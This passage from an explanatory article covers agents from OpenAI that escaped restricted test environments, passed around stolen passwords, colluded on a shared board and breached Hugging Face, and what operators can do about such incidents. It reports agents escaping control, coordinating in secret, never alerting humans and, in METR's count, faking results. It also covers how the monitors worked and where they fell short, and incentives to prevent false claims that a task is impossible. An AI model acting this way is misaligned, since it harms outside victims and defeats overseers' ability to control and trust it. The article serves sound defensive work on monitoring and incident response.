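Most businesses can't go that far. An agent that books flights, for example, has to reach an airline. But businesses can still limit each agent to a short list of approved destinations. An agent that checks invoices might need the accounting system and one mailbox, but it doesn't need to reach a site that hosts AI models.

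### Watch the group as well as each agent

One agent may post a password and another may use it an hour later, so someone needs to compare activity across agents. A company can also track totals, such as how many agents write to the same place. If 200 agents with unrelated tasks suddenly start using one folder, staff should find out why, even if each message looks harmless.

OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the July tests. By the end of October, it was monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It was also monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

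To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded behaviour. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation. It already knew what had gone wrong in July, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of incident.

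The September escape was a more realistic test. The monitors flagged it in about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until nine days after agents had first entered Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI found that its system had underrated the severity of some similar cases. In some of them, the system treated an agent as having failed to reach the outside because it did not get the information it sought, even though the agent's requests had already left the isolated environment.

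SmarterX estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the watched models, or about $200,000 for every $1 million a company spends on running them. A business with a few agents would spend much less, but it would still need someone to read the alerts.

A second model can review an agent's risky actions before they happen and either block them or ask the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its version of this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July record it tested. Such a reviewer could protect an account before anyone enters it, but it could miss a plan spread over many agents if it sees only one action at a time.

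### Stop the run before investigating everything

An early alarm is of little use if nobody stops the agents. In July, agents posted more than a thousand messages on a new board within three hours. OpenAI's August plan called for staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert, but in September the company let the run continue for about two and a half hours. It revised its procedures after that delay.

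OpenAI also promised a central process that would define which behaviour is serious, who responds and who may stop a run. This should make staff less likely to let a test continue after an alert, as they did in June, provided the people in charge are willing to interrupt valuable work.

Participants in a workshop held by the US standards body NIST warned that agent failures may develop faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. By late October, OpenAI's system could automatically stop affected work in the most serious cases, reports RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

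Stopping training also delays development. In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the September escape, it paused training of its most advanced models for another 11 days, bringing the two pauses to about 25 days. It also decided not to resume training the model involved in the escape.

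Good records can let operators shut down fewer agents when some of them cause harm. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that a company that knows too little about its AI systems may have to suspend far more than necessary. If a hospital's records show which three of its agents used a stolen password, it can stop those three and any similar ones while the agents that schedule appointments keep working.

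National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices for such incidents, which NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October. The agencies advise companies to keep the evidence and to pause similar agents as well as the ones that caused the alarm. Before restarting the agents, a company should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes agents hijacked by an outsider, so a company that follows the practices also needs a plan for case 2.

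### What OpenAI has done and what others have checked

OpenAI's plan lists many items under "Changes made", but some were still in development in August. The table combines the plan with what OpenAI has reported since.

| Measure | Status according to OpenAI | Known outside check |
|---|---|---|
| End the shared credential for the software store | Reported done for new research jobs in July | None |
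| Tighter network limits | Under way in August, with a gap found in September; internet cut-off reported done by November | None |
| Monitoring | Reported done by October for its most capable models | Three-week test found weaknesses |
| Changes to training | Partly under way and partly promised in August | None |
| Central incident process | Promised in August; procedures revised after September | None |

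METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had studied the agents' behaviour in July, ran the outside test. RBC-Ukraine reports that they spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. Those findings make the test more useful than a general endorsement, but OpenAI's customers and others on the internet also need to know whether the company fixed the weaknesses.

The earlier investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident. CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI included helping to identify changes, but identifying changes does not test whether the finished controls work.

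METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models and examine their training data. Without that access, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change in training fixed the cause, though companies do have trade secrets to protect.

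### Can rules against human cartels work for agents?

People have long tried to prevent businesses from secretly cooperating at customers' expense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides those efforts into sanctions, leniency for those who report, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, and proposes a version of each for agents.

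**Sanctions** make collusion less rewarding. A company can lower an agent's score, take away its tools or exclude it from a group. In one simulation by Chica and others, a program that charged more than the market average received a penalty. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for pricing, where the forbidden behaviour can be measured exactly, but the misuse of a password is much harder to score.

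**Leniency** gives members of a cartel a reason to report it. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros, but MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. A company could similarly reward the first agent that reports a stolen password or an impossible task. This would address the lack of warnings in July, when no agent is known to have alerted a human.

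The reward for honestly reporting that a task is impossible should be worth more to an agent than cheating, but less than attempting a task it can probably solve. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing a test and would succeed 30% of the time by cheating, so cheating is worth 0.3 points on average. A guaranteed 0.4 points for an honest report would be better. But if the report earned 0.9 points, an agent with an 80% chance of solving its task properly would do better by falsely calling it impossible. Agents might also make false accusations or take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards, so someone would have to check the reports.

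**Monitoring and auditing** transfer to agents more easily, because agents' messages and actions already leave records. Idowu and colleagues recommend some random audits in addition to those that follow an alarm. Cooperation is hard to tell from coincidence, since copies of the same model may act alike without any contact.

**Market design** can make collusion harder. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder can secretly break a cartel's agreement and win, so the other members cannot trust it. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting the information agents share, changing which agents work together and mixing different models. The evidence for mixing models comes mainly from pricing experiments with rival sellers. OpenAI's agents were not rivals, and both models in the July test took part in the attack, so mixing models offers less protection in that setting.

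Companies can use **governance** rules to separate the people who benefit from a system from those who oversee it. For example, a team whose bonus depends on how many tasks its agents complete should not decide which alarms to ignore. Companies can also test a new group of agents in a simulation and then in a small trial before giving it access to real accounts.

The comparison with human cartels is weakest where it depends on punishing or rewarding individuals. An executive who goes to prison remembers why, and the punishment may deter other executives. An agent has no comparable lasting identity. If a company bans an agent for using a stranger's password and then starts another copy under a new name, the copy has no record of the offence and the ban doesn't affect it. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could also make a tiny change to a banned model and present it as new.

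Penalties may fail to deter even a single agent that has nothing left to lose. Some of OpenAI's agents believed that their scores were already ruined and took part in risky experiments to benefit others. A further penalty would hardly have changed their behavior. It could still have influenced later models if OpenAI had used it in training, but it would then have corrected the design of those models rather than deterred the agents.

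Sanctions and leniency make more sense for developers and operators than for agents, because companies have lasting identities, money and reputations. For example, regulators could reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports its own agents' break-in. Within a company, access limits are more dependable than sanctions or leniency because they work on every new copy of an agent, whether or not it remembers anything.

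### An order of work for operators

Many operators rent their agents and cannot change how the developer trained them, but they control which accounts the agents can use. A law firm's guide on Mondaq advises companies to track their use of AI, set clear limits, keep records and practise their response. A travel agency with 30 booking agents could start in this order:

1. **List the agents.** Record what each one does, which model it uses, which accounts it can reach and which employee is responsible for it. A company with robots should list those too.
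2. **Limit each agent's access.** Give each agent its own short-lived credential for the job it does. An agent that compares hotel prices doesn't need customers' passport details.
3. **Remove shared write access that is not needed.** If all 30 agents can edit one folder but only two have to, let the other 28 read it or keep them out.
4. **Name who may stop a run.** Choose a deputy as well, and let either of them act without asking the manager whose bookings will suffer. Saul (2026), who leads Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises deciding beforehand what the company can isolate without breaking its main service, and what it would cost to do nothing.
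5. **Rehearse the stop.** In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure. The agency should also try the real controls. Switching off one machine may not stop an agent that can work through other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, so staff must be able to cancel its credentials too. A rehearsal might reveal that four of the 30 agents can still send email after the supposed shutdown.
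6. **Tell affected outsiders promptly.** Say which account or system the agent entered, when, and what it may have copied, even if the investigation is unfinished.

Companies often do the last step badly. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga notes that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, and criticises the October practices for neglecting victims. The criticism is only partly fair, because the practices tell companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. But they are voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The travel agency should therefore decide in advance who will contact an affected customer and how soon, since she can't replace a stolen password until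 she knows it was stolen.
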